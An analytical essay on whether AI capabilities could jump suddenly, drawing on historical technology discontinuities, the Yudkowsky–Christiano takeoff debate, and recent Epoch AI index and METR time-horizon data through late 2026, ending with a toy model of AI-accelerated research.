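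Whether a technology appears to have jumped depends heavily on the measure chosen. The first transatlantic telegraph took 16 hours to send 98 words, so a ship would have been faster for a message of more than about 1,400 words. Jumps were most common in product features, such as the size of a ship, which are desirable but not the main point of the product. The 16 trends in product features averaged 4.6 jumps each, compared with 0.7 for the other 22 trends. If AI follows the same pattern, a model's score on one test is more likely to jump than its overall usefulness. However, features are also easier to measure, which may explain part of the difference.

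Neither of the two AI trends in the study had a jump of ten years or more. AlexNet, a neural network that won an image-recognition contest in 2012, was a few years ahead of a trend that was only two years long. The jump in chess ratings in 2008 was worth about four years. Ten years is a very high threshold for a field as fast as AI, so these results are less reassuring than they seem. Four years of progress separate the first version of ChatGPT from the models of December 2026, and the 1% figure does not measure the chance of a single advance of that size.

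Jumps often came with a lasting change of pace. Fifteen of the 38 trends sped up or slowed down sharply, and in fourteen of them at least one such change coincided with a jump. For example, the record temperature for superconductors rose by 0.41 degrees a year before the ceramic superconductor of 1987 and by 5.7 degrees a year afterwards. Grace presents the pattern as a quick observation that needs checking, but if it is right, a jump in AI would be a reason to expect more fast progress. There are exceptions, such as the pyramids, which broke height records for a century and then went unsurpassed for nearly four thousand years.

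### Nuclear weapons

Over about a thousand years, explosives went from about half the power of TNT per unit of weight to about twice. The nuclear weapons of 1945 were about 4,500 times as powerful as TNT. AI Impacts' *Effect of nuclear weapons on historic trends in explosives* estimates that this jump equaled about 7,000 years of progress if the earlier trend was exponential, and more than 3,000 if it was linear.

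AI Impacts' *What's up with nuclear weapons?* attributes the jump mainly to the source of the energy, rather than to the chain reaction's need for a critical mass of material. Chemical explosives rearrange the bonds between atoms, while nuclear weapons split the nucleus, which stores vastly more energy per gram. Timing also mattered, because the United States tried to build the bomb almost as soon as its scientists realised they could. By then the bomb was already worth a huge sum, and the Manhattan Project cost about $23 billion in 2018 dollars. If physicists had understood fission decades earlier, when nobody could afford such a project, people would have had more warning.

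The jump in explosive power from nuclear weapons was not clearly a jump in value for money. In 2014 dollars, a ton of TNT cost about $10,500 in 1920. The same explosive energy from one more nuclear bomb of the 1946 type cost about $16,800, or about $111,000 including a share of the cost of the factories. The comparison is rough because the TNT figure leaves out the cost of the rest of the bomb.

AI Impacts has a theory about why value for money should be steadier than technical performance. Suppose guns became a hundred times more useful once their bullets passed 500 metres a second. Manufacturers would be willing to spend almost a hundred times as much to reach that speed. The first gun to do so would be far better than its predecessors but also far more expensive, so buyers would gain much less than the jump in speed suggests.

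For AI, the equivalent of fission would be a new method that got thousands of times more ability from the same computing power. Companies already have the data centres to exploit such a discovery at once, as the United States did with fission. But known methods have improved far more slowly. Epoch AI estimates that training efficiency grows sixfold per year, and at that rate a thousandfold gain takes almost four years. If someone did find such a method, the cost of the first bombs suggests that the first systems might be no cheaper than the people whose work they did.

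### Aeroplanes over the Atlantic

The aeroplane's record-breaking Atlantic crossing required no new source of energy. The Wright brothers' plane of 1903 had a top speed of about 30 miles an hour, roughly the average speed of the fastest ocean liner in 1909. If it could have crossed the Atlantic at that speed, it would have been about six years ahead of the ships, too little to count as a jump. But early planes flew only hundreds of feet, and a non-stop crossing required a range of about 1,600 miles.

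Planes improved for sixteen years after 1903 without affecting the transatlantic speed record. Those gains all showed up in the record at once in 1919, when John Alcock and Arthur Brown flew across in a converted bomber in about 16 hours, around four times as fast as the best liner.

Someone who tracked the range and speed of planes could have predicted this. Grace makes the same point about missiles. A ballistic missile is unpowered for most of its flight, so it must reach about 7,000 knots to cross the Atlantic by even the shortest route, far faster than any plane of the 1950s. The first missile with enough range was therefore bound to break the speed record by a large margin.

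AI could produce this kind of jump without any sudden advance in research. A model can already write a page much faster than a person, but it may still be unable to run a two-month project because it forgets what it learned in the first week. If memory improved gradually from one model to the next, the first model able to finish the project might do it in a day. Records of how quickly such projects are completed would show a huge jump, but researchers who had been testing the models' memory would have expected it.

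Competition may make jumps like this less likely. In the steamship era, liners competed for the Blue Riband, an unofficial title for the fastest crossing, and the record rose in small steps. Once planes took over, fewer people seem to have tried for the record, and it rose more unevenly. AI Impacts treats this as weak evidence that jumps occur where a measure gets less attention. AI companies compete intensely on ability, which would favour small steps, although they can compete only on abilities they know how to improve.

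### From apes to people

The historical rate is only a starting point if general AI differs from other technologies. In *Will AI see sudden progress?*, Grace (2018) introduced a list of reasons to think that it does and found none of them very compelling. Many people who had studied the question disagreed, so Grace suspected that the list was missing something. The list predates GPT-3, so the success of large language models is a useful test of it.

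The most disputed reason to think general AI would be an exception comes from evolution. Humans and chimpanzees have had separate ancestors for only a few million years, and their brains are similar in most ways, but only humans build power stations. In a written debate in September 2021, Yudkowsky and Christiano disagreed about what this implies for AI. Yudkowsky argued that natural selection shaped the human brain for tasks such as chipping hand-axes and outwitting other humans, and that the same brain also turned out to be capable of nuclear physics. He concluded that a small change in design can produce a vast range of new abilities, and that AI researchers might come across a similar change.

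Christiano replies that evolution did not select animals for usefulness. Chimpanzees are good at surviving and reproducing in their own surroundings but nearly useless as engineers, because nothing selected them for engineering. AI developers do select for usefulness, so they should find weak and partly useful versions of general intelligence first. AI Impacts adds that humans may owe much of their success to language and shared inventions rather than to superior individual intelligence.

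Yudkowsky objected that this shows only that AI could develop differently, not that it will. *Continuing the takeoffs debate*, a critique of Christiano's reply, calls the arguments on this subject speculative and ends up only slightly closer to expecting a very fast takeoff.

Large language models have strengthened Christiano's reply. They could attempt almost any written task years before they could do most of them well, like the intermediate creatures missing between chimpanzees and humans. Yudkowsky acknowledged in 2021 that GPT-3 was general in a way, but called its generality "weirdly shallow" and thought a deeper kind might still arrive suddenly. He was also right that breadth can come with little extra work. Developers trained models to predict text and got some ability to translate, do arithmetic and write programs without building a separate system for each.

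A related argument is that, since a human brain is about three times as big as a chimpanzee's, a similar increase in computing power might take AI from mediocre to brilliant. AI Impacts replied that if more hardware brought such large gains, developers would already be using enormous amounts of it by the time they got close to general AI.

This reply was weaker in 2018 than it is now. GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019, had 1.5 billion parameters, and GPT-3 had 175 billion a year later. Developers evidently could have improved their models cheaply by making them larger, but had largely not done so. Yudkowsky pointed to how many abilities seemed to "click" at once in GPT-3. Companies have since spent heavily on larger training runs, so another hundredfold increase in a single year would be much harder to pay for.

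### One missing algorithm

Intelligence might depend on one simple idea that nobody has found yet. If so, discovering it could turn narrow AI into general AI almost at once. People who find this plausible point out that evolution produced human intelligence quickly, and that playing Go well may take much the same thinking as many other intellectual tasks.

AI Impacts replied that people have invented many simple things, yet jumps are rare. Anyone who expects a jump in general AI would have to show that intelligence is simpler than other inventions and that very simple inventions tend to cause jumps. AI Impacts also considered whether deep learning, the training of neural networks with many layers, already contained the crucial idea. If so, progress would depend mostly on more hardware and adjustments, and would probably be gradual.

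Scaling has made the first part of this reply less convincing. Most large language models use the transformer, a network design that Google researchers published in 2017, and developers have given these models a very wide range of abilities by adding data and computing power. That is roughly what one would expect if general intelligence were fairly simple. But it also means that at least part of the discovery has already been made, and the transformer did not produce general AI in one leap.

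There could still be another idea to find. GPT-5 scored zero for storing new long-term memories in tests by Hendrycks and colleagues, and more computing power had not fixed that by 2025. A simple method that let a model keep learning while in use might be the closest thing left to a missing algorithm. Its effect would depend on how well the first version worked. If early versions forgot half of what they learned, users would see gradual improvement even though the idea had arrived suddenly.

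### Cheap copies

Training a model takes far more computing power than running one copy of it. A company that had just trained the first general AI could therefore run a great many copies on the same computers, and the world might go from having no artificial experts to having millions within days.

However, low-cost copying is normal for software. A company can put a better music player on millions of machines, but those machines already have one that is only slightly worse. AI Impacts concluded that copying can amplify a jump but not create one. If the first general AI replaced millions of copies of a system that was nearly as good, total machine intelligence would rise only a little.

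The spread of chat apps supports this, since a new model usually replaces an older one that people were already using for the same purposes. But AI Impacts also expected people to adopt new software gradually because they already had something similar, and this part of the reply looks weaker now. A company that runs its model on servers can switch all its users to a new one without asking them to install anything. If a company did produce a model far above the trend, the model could reach hundreds of millions of people in a day, as long as the company had enough computers to run it.

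### Uneven skills

A machine has to do every essential part of a job before it can replace the person who does it. By the time it manages the hardest part, it may be far better than people at the rest. AI Impacts gives the example of self-driving cars. If they are not allowed on the road until they can handle every situation, they may by then be much better than people at noticing bicycles. Cycling might then suddenly become safer as the cars spread.

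The usual reply is that machines help people before they replace them. Drivers already use computers to find their way, so self-driving cars will not suddenly improve navigation. Similar changes happen whenever one technology replaces another, yet large jumps are rare. AI Impacts admits that the reply does not work for every skill, since a human driver cannot use the fast reactions of a computer that steers badly.

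The argument from uneven skills has weakened less since 2018 than the other reasons to expect a jump. More than a billion people use chat apps, many for parts of their work, as the reply predicted. But the models have become extremely uneven. On the scale used by Hendrycks and colleagues, GPT-5 got full marks for mathematics and none for storing memories. Filling the memory gap would add at most ten points out of a hundred, but in an office it might turn a tool that helps an accountant into a system that does the accountant's whole job, much faster. As with the aeroplane, a gradual gain in one ability could put years of progress in the others to use.

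### Hanson, Yudkowsky and Christiano

The economist Robin Hanson has argued against a sudden jump since debating Yudkowsky in 2008. AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson* summarises his argument that innovation comes mostly from many small improvements, with an occasional larger one. He said academic progress, measured by citations, follows the same pattern, and he saw no field in which a few papers supplied most of the progress. He did not think AI progress would be "lumpy" enough for human-level systems to arrive without much warning, and he expected them to be at least a century away. The AI boom at the time of the conversation looked to him like the earlier ones.

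The comparison with earlier booms no longer holds up well, since none of them gave a billion people access to general-purpose AI. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, Hanson also expected the first human-level AIs to be copies of human brains running on computers, and machine learning has advanced far faster than brain copying. But his claim about small improvements does not depend on either forecast. The claim is also not especially comforting, since Hanson expects artificial life to take over the Earth eventually, according to Hanania's *Robin Hanson Says You're Going to Live*.

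Yudkowsky's main objection to arguments for gradual progress is that a slightly worse version of a technology can have almost none of its effect. He suggests that Bitcoin, for example, had no predecessor a year earlier with 95% of its ideas and a tenth as many transactions. His clearest example is a nuclear reactor. If each generation of neutrons is 0.999 times as large as the one before, the reaction dies away, and after 10,000 generations about one neutron in 22,000 is left. At 1.001 times, the number grows about 22,000-fold over the same period. The two reactors are nearly identical in design, and an engineer could turn one into the other within an hour. Yudkowsky thinks AI that improves itself could cross a similar threshold.

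He also expects little warning from the economy. Regulation and bureaucracy would keep useful AI out of many industries, so the most advanced prototypes would be in laboratories, well ahead of anything on sale. The rapid spread of chat apps counts against part of this, because it shows that hundreds of millions of people can adopt a general-purpose model within a few years. The rest could still be right, since people can use an app every day without raising economic output much.

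In the same debate, Christiano argued that the prospect of profit would lead people to build the intermediate systems. If an AI that could take over the world is worth a certain sum to train, then six months earlier it was probably worth spending half as much on one that could only transform the world, because its owner would make enormous profits in the meantime. He expected bad coding assistants, then slightly better ones, and large gains in programming speed well before AI became overwhelmingly powerful. Yudkowsky thought that Codex, OpenAI's programming model of 2021, had appeared suddenly at a surprisingly high level, while Christiano thought it was still almost useless and would improve smoothly.

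Yudkowsky and Christiano also disagreed about AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that beat one of the world's best Go players in 2016. Yudkowsky thought it broke the trend while using little that was new in AI. In a later conversation with Yudkowsky and Cotra, Christiano still thought Yudkowsky was overestimating the jump. He explained it partly by the fact that few people had put serious money into Go programs before DeepMind assigned a large team to the problem. A neglected field can improve abruptly when a rich company invests in it, but general AI is no longer neglected. In 2021 Christiano guessed that the world spent about $10 billion a year on AI research, and he expected this to reach trillions before AI transformed the economy.

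Both men have acknowledged that events can count against their views. Yudkowsky said that between 2015 and 2020 AI had moved even further from Hanson's picture than he had predicted, and he counted this as his own mistake. Christiano thought Yudkowsky's views had mostly led to wrong predictions for those years. In a November 2021 conversation with Christiano, Yudkowsky suggested that EfficientZero, a program reported to learn Atari games from only 100,000 frames of play, would refute Christiano's view of frontier AI if the result was real. A few weeks earlier, he had described a different result as slight evidence for Christiano's view.

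Their positions are closer than they sound. Christiano expects change to be continuous but far faster than most economists would predict, and Astral Codex Ten reports that he gave about a one-in-three chance of a fast takeoff. He also described how gradual research could end in a jump. If people were unwilling or unable for years to let AI speed up AI research, and then began to, all the delayed progress could arrive at once.

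## Have AI capabilities risen steadily since 2023?

When Yudkowsky and Christiano debated in 2021, nobody had a scale for comparing many AI models over several years. Researchers now have two, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) and METR's time horizon. Both show a lull of about a year after GPT-4 came out in March 2023, a speed-up during 2024, and fast but fairly regular progress since then. One or two models in 2026 may have arrived several months ahead of the trend.

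### How Epoch AI builds its index

No single test can track AI progress for long, because a test that challenged GPT-4 is usually too easy to separate the models of 2026, and GPT-4 would have scored close to zero on a test hard enough to do so. Epoch AI therefore links many tests through the models that have taken more than one. Its formula is score = σ(α × (C − D)), where C is the model's ability, D is the test's difficulty, and α sets how steeply scores rise with ability. σ is the logistic function, an S-shaped curve defined by σ(x) = 1 ÷ (1 + e⁻ˣ).

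Suppose α is 1 for both an easy test and a hard one. Model A takes only the easy test and scores 27%, which puts it one unit below that test's difficulty. Model B scores 73% on the easy test and 12% on the hard one, which puts it one unit above the first and two below the second, so the hard test is three units harder. Model C takes only the hard test and scores 50%, which puts it level with that test and two units above B. Since B is two units above A, C is four units above A, even though A and C never took the same test.

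Real scores never fit together this neatly, so Epoch AI finds the abilities, difficulties and values of α that come closest to matching all the recorded scores at once. The units are arbitrary, so it fixes Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150 and places every other model relative to those two.

A model's score can shift when Epoch AI adds data, even if the model has not changed. Gemini 3 Pro scored 154.0 in an earlier edition and 153.1 in the September 2026 data. The set of tests changes too. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) announced in July that seven more tests would count towards the index. To estimate the uncertainty, the researchers recalculate the index on 500 resampled versions of the data. GPT-5.5 Pro scores 161.7, with a 90% interval from 159.0 to 164.9.

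### The speed-up of 2024

GPT-4 scored 126.2 on the index, and almost a year passed before Claude 3 Opus beat it by 0.3 points. Epoch AI found that, as of July 2026, no other model had held the top score for nearly as long. OpenAI's o1 was second, at just over three months. The best score had reached only 130.0 by June 2024. In September 2024, OpenAI released o1-mini and o1-preview, the first reasoning models.

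Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (April 2026) examined whether progress had sped up on four measures: the ECI, the logarithm of METR's time horizon, an index of mathematics tests, and an index built from WeirdML V2, a test in which models write code. The researchers fitted eight curves to each measure, from the slowest, a single straight line, to the fastest, a hyperbola that reaches infinity on a particular date.

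The researchers scored the curves on prediction, because a flexible curve can fit every past point closely and still predict the next one badly. They fitted each curve to the scores of models released before a cutoff date, used it to predict later scores, then moved the cutoff forward by one model and repeated this. They ranked the curves mainly by the size of their errors over the six months after each cutoff.

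Two separate straight lines, one for reasoning models and one for other models, gave the best predictions on three of the four measures. The reasoning line started higher and rose two to three times as fast. The result held when Epoch AI counted only the main numbered releases from the biggest companies, and when it filled in a value for every day so that more frequent releases would not look like faster progress. Several curves that bend upwards predicted nearly as well, so Epoch AI could not determine the exact rate.

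WeirdML V2 was the only exception, with a single straight line best predicting its scores. Models on this test get five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, and developers have not trained them much for such conditions. But the WeirdML data include only about a year of models from before the change, so a speed-up could have gone unnoticed.

The three measures on which progress sped up focus heavily on mathematics and programming, where a computer can check the answer. This makes those subjects well suited to reinforcement learning, in which developers reward a model for correct results. Progress may have sped up less, or not at all, on work that is harder to check.

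The September data make it possible to size the break. On 12 September 2024, Epoch AI's line for reasoning models stood at 137.3 and its line for older models at 132.6. The older line was rising by 6.4 points a year, so

(137.3 − 132.6) ÷ 6.4 ≈ 0.73 years, or about nine months

The new line then rose by about 14 points a year, more than twice the old pace. By June 2026, the best model was almost 19 points above where the old line would have been. Fewer than five of those points came from the initial jump, and most came from the faster pace that followed.

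The nine-month figure relies on hindsight, because five of the ten models behind the older line came out after o1-mini. A forecaster in September 2024 would have known only that the best score had risen from 126.2 to 130.0 in fifteen months, or about 3 points a year. At that pace, o1-mini was about two years early. But progress had looked slow in those months partly because GPT-4 had been so far ahead when it came out, scoring about seven points more than GPT-3.5 had a year earlier.

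The score of o1-mini alone was not enough to establish the break, because at 136.6 it is inside the 90% band around the older line, which runs from about 127 to 138 on that date. Three months later, o1 scored 142.7, well above the band. The change is also hard to date. An earlier analysis by Epoch AI found that growth in the ECI sped up by 90% in April 2024, five months before any reasoning model was on sale, and that growth in METR's time horizon sped up by 40% in October. With so few models in each period, a jump in September is hard to distinguish from a gradual bend a few months earlier.

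Since the break, progress on the index has been regular. Thirteen reasoning models set a new record between September 2024 and June 2026, and each was within about two points, or two months, of the trend line. Some of that regularity is expected, because Epoch AI fitted the line to those same thirteen scores. The data also leave out Claude Mythos Preview, the model most likely to have broken the pattern.

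### Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-6.2 Astra

Anthropic announced Mythos Preview in April 2026 and at first gave it only to selected partners. The company calculates its own version of the index. According to *Epoch AI*, a page of online notes about the model's tests, this version draws on about 300 models, mostly from the public data, but hundreds of its tests are internal. Its points are therefore not the same size as Epoch AI's. Dividing each company's points by the slope of its own line gives months of progress, which are easier to compare.

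In the system card for Claude Opus 4.7, the document that reports the model's test results, Anthropic fitted a line to the scores of its best models up to Opus 4.6. The line rises by 13.6 points a year. Mythos Preview was 5.8 points above it, or about five months ahead of the trend. Opus 4.7 came out nine days after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview and was only one point above the line, which is within the margin of error.

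Mythos Preview was still Anthropic's best model, so the company had not lost ground. Leaked information suggests that Mythos Preview belongs to a larger class of model than Opus. If so, the two would not be expected to follow the same trend. But Opus 4.7 shows that whatever produced the jump had not yet spread to the company's other models.

It was also too early to tell whether Mythos Preview had started a faster trend. Anthropic calculated that the pace had risen from 15.5 to 28.8 points a year if the change began with Opus 4.5, or from 15.7 to 67.4 if it began with Opus 4.6. The estimate is not much use for forecasting, because moving the starting point by one model more than doubles it. Later data fit the lower figure better. EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026) reported METR's November estimate that progress on Anthropic's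 index had been 1.9 times as fast since October 2025, though the cause is uncertain.

The public index showed no such change up to September. Claude Fable 5 set a record of 162.5 in June, half a point above the line. No model in the data beat it over the next twelve weeks, and by then the extended line had reached 165. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra took the record in September, according to MindStudio's *GPT-6 Astra Benchmarks*.

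According to one unconfirmed figure, its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, scored 174 in November. Epoch AI's published data stop before either model. If the figure is right, the model scored six points above the extended line's value of 168.0 on 12 November, just inside the 90% band of 164.5 to 174.1. Even if the trend had not changed, about one record-setting model in twenty should land above the band by chance.

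| Model | Index | Points above the line | Line's rise per year | Time ahead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First reasoning models, September 2024 | Epoch AI | 4.7 | 6.4 | 9 months |
| Claude Mythos Preview, April 2026 | Anthropic | 5.8 | 13.6 | 5 months |
| Claude Opus 4.7, April 2026 | Anthropic | 1.0 | 13.6 | Under 1 month |
| GPT-6.2 Astra, November 2026 (unconfirmed) | Epoch AI | 6.0 | 14.2 | 5 months |

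The possible jumps of 2026 are slightly bigger in points than the one in 2024, but they represent fewer months of progress because the trend is now much steeper. All of them are far smaller than the ten-year threshold that AI Impacts used for ships and bridges. A five-month jump is also not far above the error in a single score, since a margin of three points either way equals about two and a half months at the current pace.

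### METR's time horizon

METR measures AI against the time that people need. It pays skilled programmers and other specialists to do a set of computing tasks and records how long they take. It then runs each model six times on every task and fits a curve:

chance of success = σ(β × (log h − log t))

Here *t* is the time a person needs, β is how quickly success falls as tasks get longer, and *h* is the time horizon, the task length at which the chance of success is 50%. In August 2025, GPT-5 had a horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes and an 80% chance of completing 25-minute tasks, according to *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025). Those figures imply a β of about 0.8, and the formula gives GPT-5 roughly a one-in-four chance of completing a task that takes a person eight hours.

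METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that the time horizon measures a task's difficulty by how long people take to do it. The name leads many people to think it measures how long the AI works, but models usually finish several times faster than people. The people timed are new to the task, like a freelancer on the first day, so someone who knew the project well would need less time. The 50% chance of success is an average across tasks. On tasks about as long as GPT-5's horizon, the model always succeeded at a third, always failed at another third and had mixed results on the rest.

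The horizon, like the ECI, shows a lull after GPT-4. GPT-4 had a horizon of about four minutes in March 2023, and so did Claude 3 Opus a year later. Growth then sped up. *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (Greenblatt, 2025) estimates the first three doubling times below. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports the last, which is from METR's November 2026 update.

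| Period | Doubling time | Growth in a year |
|---|---|---|
| Long-run average, as of August 2025 | About 210 days | 3.3 times |
| 2024 | About 185 days | 3.9 times |
| January to August 2025 | About 135 days | 6.5 times |
| Recent models, November 2026 | 3.6 months | 10 times |

Greenblatt had thought much larger training runs might raise the horizon to eight hours by August 2025. It reached just over two hours, and Greenblatt saw no very large jumps along the way.

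Some of the speed-up in 2024 may come from the tasks themselves. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed METR's results for 228 tasks and 26 models without assuming that difficulty for AI rises steadily with the logarithm of the time humans take. Between 2 and 30 minutes, longer tasks were hardly any harder for AI. A small gain in ability can therefore take a model from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one, but going from 30 minutes to 5 hours takes a much larger gain. The best models crossed the easy stretch soon after Claude 3 Opus. This effect cannot explain the even faster growth since 2025, which has all been above 30 minutes, where difficulty rises at a nearly constant rate.

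The human times are uncertain too, because METR has to estimate some of them and leaves out failed attempts. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, recalculated the results with this uncertainty included, and the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version. The horizons were much less certain, and a consistent error in the human times could make them 2.3 times too long or too short. The doubling time could also be wrong if METR gave the hardest tasks to its fastest people, a possible bias that remains untested.

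### Running out of tasks

By early 2026, the best models could do most of METR's tasks. The tasks used for the original measurements mostly took people eight hours or less, according to METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026). When METR (2026) enlarged the set to 228 tasks in January, 31 of them took eight hours or more. METR had measured human times for only five of those 31 and had to estimate the rest.

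To estimate a model's horizon, METR needs some tasks that the model usually completes and some that it usually fails. A model that succeeds at nearly everything could have a horizon of 15 hours or 50. METR initially gave Opus 4.6 a horizon of 14.5 hours. In March it corrected a curve-fitting mistake, and the estimate fell to about 12. Cotra (2026) notes in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that the interval around that estimate runs from 5.3 to 66 hours.

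METR could give only a lower bound of 16 hours for Mythos Preview, with an interval from 8.5 to 55 hours, and it warned in May that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. The interval spans a factor of 6.5, or 2.7 doublings, which is about eleven months of progress at a doubling time of four months. METR's measure was therefore too imprecise to confirm or rule out the five-month jump that Anthropic found for the same model.

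Growth was still fast enough to surprise people who follow it closely. In January 2026, Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, forecast that the best time horizon would reach 24 hours by the end of the year; her 80th percentile was 40 hours. Opus 4.6 reached half the 24-hour forecast within a month. In March, Cotra wrote that her forecast already felt much too conservative.

On 20 November, METR published a new version of its time-horizon measure, with much longer tasks, in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). The paper's full title adds that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". By the new measure, GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and the horizon is still growing exponentially. If a working week is 40 hours, the model is at the 80th percentile of Cotra's forecast, with several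 weeks of the year left. The comparison is loose because METR has changed the tasks.

The models did much worse on the update's open-ended tasks, which depend on judgement. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked them to design new tests of AI, and its staff found none of the tests useful. The models were also worse than people at grading philosophical arguments. These results support Epoch AI's caution that the speed-up may be limited to work that a computer can check. They don't show how fast the models' judgement is improving, because METR has no earlier results on these tasks.

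Data from ordinary work suggest a slower pace. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares horizons inside OpenAI and Google with others' extrapolations from ECI scores. For an 80% chance of success, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's real one and 41 times as long as Google's. OpenAI's horizon also grew much more slowly between June and October than the trend would predict. Real projects are messier than METR's tasks, and METR finds that models do substantially worse when people judge the whole result than when an automatic check does. But employees may also hand over harder work as models improve, which would make the internal horizons grow more slowly than the models' ability. The internal data are therefore better evidence that the extrapolated horizons are too long for ordinary work than that progress has slowed.

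### How one test can leap

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of small interactive puzzles, similar to simple video games, in which the player has to work out the rules and the goal by trying things. When the ARC Prize Foundation released it in March 2026, people could solve every puzzle, but the best AI models scored under 1%. In September, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with the standard setup. In November, GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3%, according to ARC Prize figures that Zvi Mowshowitz quoted in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*.

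Broader measures rose much less over the same months. GPT-6 Astra scored 53 on a combined index from Artificial Analysis (2026), six points more than the previous OpenAI model. The ECI formula shows how scores can rise quickly on one measure and slowly on another. Suppose that ability rises by 3.5 points a quarter, the current pace on the ECI, and that two invented tests are equally difficult (D = 166), but one separates models sharply (α = 0.6) and the other gradually (α = 0.1).

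| | March | June | September | December |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ability | 158.5 | 162 | 165.5 | 169 |
| Score on the sharp test | 1% | 8% | 43% | 86% |
| Score on the gradual test | 32% | 40% | 49% | 57% |

Ability rises by the same amount each quarter. But on the sharp test, where most questions are set at about the same difficulty, most of the gain comes within six months, as models pass that level. An index that combines dozens of tests rises slowly because only a few of them are rising steeply at any time. ARC-AGI-3 may be a sharp test, in which case its scores could have risen without a jump in general ability. Showing that would require scores from many more models.

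The software around the model also affects scores. For GPT-6 Astra, changing the setup raised the ARC-AGI-3 score from 62.7% to 99.9%. GPT-6.2 Astra reached 100% with a setup adapted for OpenAI's models, nearly 30 points above its standard result. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* gives only the 99.9% figure for the earlier model. A chart running from a standard score in March to an adapted one in November would exaggerate the improvement. Popular tests also attract effort, and preparing a model for one kind of puzzle may improve its score far more than its other abilities.

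Scores on other tests have hardly changed. In EBR-bench, models repeatedly play a complex board game, Earthborne Rangers, which should let them learn from their mistakes. Epoch AI reported in July that it had seen little evidence of learning. Models made dramatic gains on ARC-AGI-3 in 2026 but almost none on EBR-bench up to the summer.

### Was reasoning a one-time boost?

In February 2026, Ge, Bastani and Bastani argued in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* that the same data could support a slowdown. They fitted an S-shaped curve to the time horizons of fifteen leading models released up to November 2025. Such a curve accelerates until its turning point, then slows as it approaches a ceiling. The fitted curve's turning point was 6 June 2025, eight months before the paper appeared.

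Their second model splits ability into two parts:

h = γ₁ × b × (1 + γ₂ × r)

Here *b* is the strength of the basic model, *r* is what training in reasoning adds to it, and the γs set how much each counts. Both *b* and *r* follow S-shaped curves, and since they multiply, *r* can begin to rise just as *b* levels off. If three new methods arrive one after another and each eventually makes the horizon ten times as long, the horizon grows a thousandfold along a fairly smooth curve, then stops growing unless someone finds a fourth. By this account, bigger models drove progress until the turning point for *b* in November 2024, and then reasoning took over. The turning point for reasoning would come in June 2026, and from about July the forecast would fall behind METR's exponential.

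Ge and colleagues did not claim to have proved this. They called continued exponential growth plausible and wanted to show how fragile such forecasts are. They acknowledged that they had fitted and judged their curves on the same data, and asked others to check the forecasts against later models.

The single S-curve failed to predict later models. An S-curve reaches half its ceiling at its turning point, which this one put around June 2025. The best horizons then were 1 hour 32 minutes for o3 and 1 hour 50 minutes for Grok 4, so the ceiling would be between three and four hours. Opus 4.5 passed that in November 2025, five days after the release of the last model in the data. Even the low end of the interval for Opus 4.6, 5.3 hours, is above the ceiling. On the data that Ge and colleagues used, this curve fitted best, with less than a tenth of the squared error of METR's exponential, but it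 still missed the next model, which is why Epoch AI scored its curves on prediction.

The two-part model is harder to dismiss because it differs from METR's trend only after July 2026. With a doubling time of seven months, GPT-5's horizon would have grown to about seven hours by then. If the basic part had nearly levelled off, the reasoning part could at most double that horizon, to about fourteen hours. GPT-6 Astra's horizon is far longer, at about a working week, though METR measured it with new tasks. The record on Epoch AI's index did not rise from June to September, which briefly gave the two-part model some support. GPT-6 Astra then set a new record, and the pause of about three months was no longer than o1's time at the top.

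These results refute the forecast dates more clearly than the idea behind them. Ge and colleagues expected progress to level off unless researchers made another breakthrough on the scale of reasoning, and perhaps some laboratory did. If so, the steady line since 2024 could be several separate advances that happened to come close together. METR rejects the S-curve because it sees no sign of slowing, but also notes that the early part of an S-curve looks exponential. At that stage, tiny differences in the data can put the estimated ceiling almost anywhere, so even very regular growth gives little warning of when it will slow.

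## Is AI speeding up its own development enough to cause a jump?

A speed-up or a slowdown could follow regular growth with little warning. The most likely cause of a speed-up is AI that does AI research, because better AI could help produce still better AI sooner. OpenAI and Anthropic both report that this has begun. Whether it could put AI years ahead of its trend depends on how much work each improvement saves and how much harder the next one is to find.

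### The feedback loop in numbers

Suppose a company's newest model can write the code for experiments and monitor training runs, which used to take up much of the researchers' week. The researchers can now test more ideas, and the company uses the ones that work to train its next model, which takes over more of the work. Two things slow this cycle. Researchers find the easy ideas first, so each further gain takes more work. They also need computer chips to test their ideas, and a better model does not give them more chips.

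In a simple model of this loop, one round is the time the company takes to double the amount of research work its AI can do on the same chips. After each round, research goes *a* times as fast, but the next doubling takes *b* times as much work, so

time for the next round = time for the last round × b ÷ a

If *a* is larger than *b*, each round is shorter than the last. If they are equal, progress is steady, and if *b* is larger, the loop fades. Computing power affects *a*. Suppose that

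research speed = √(labour × computing power for experiments)

Research goes twice as fast if labour and chips both double, but only 1.41 times as fast if labour alone doubles. In the table, the first round in each case takes twelve months.

| Case | a | b | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-feeding: chips double along with labour | 2 | 1.5 | 12 months | 9 months | 6.8 months |
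| Fading: ideas get harder too quickly | 2 | 2.5 | 12 months | 15 months | 18.8 months |
| Fixed computing power | 1.41 | 1.5 | 12 months | 12.7 months | 13.5 months |

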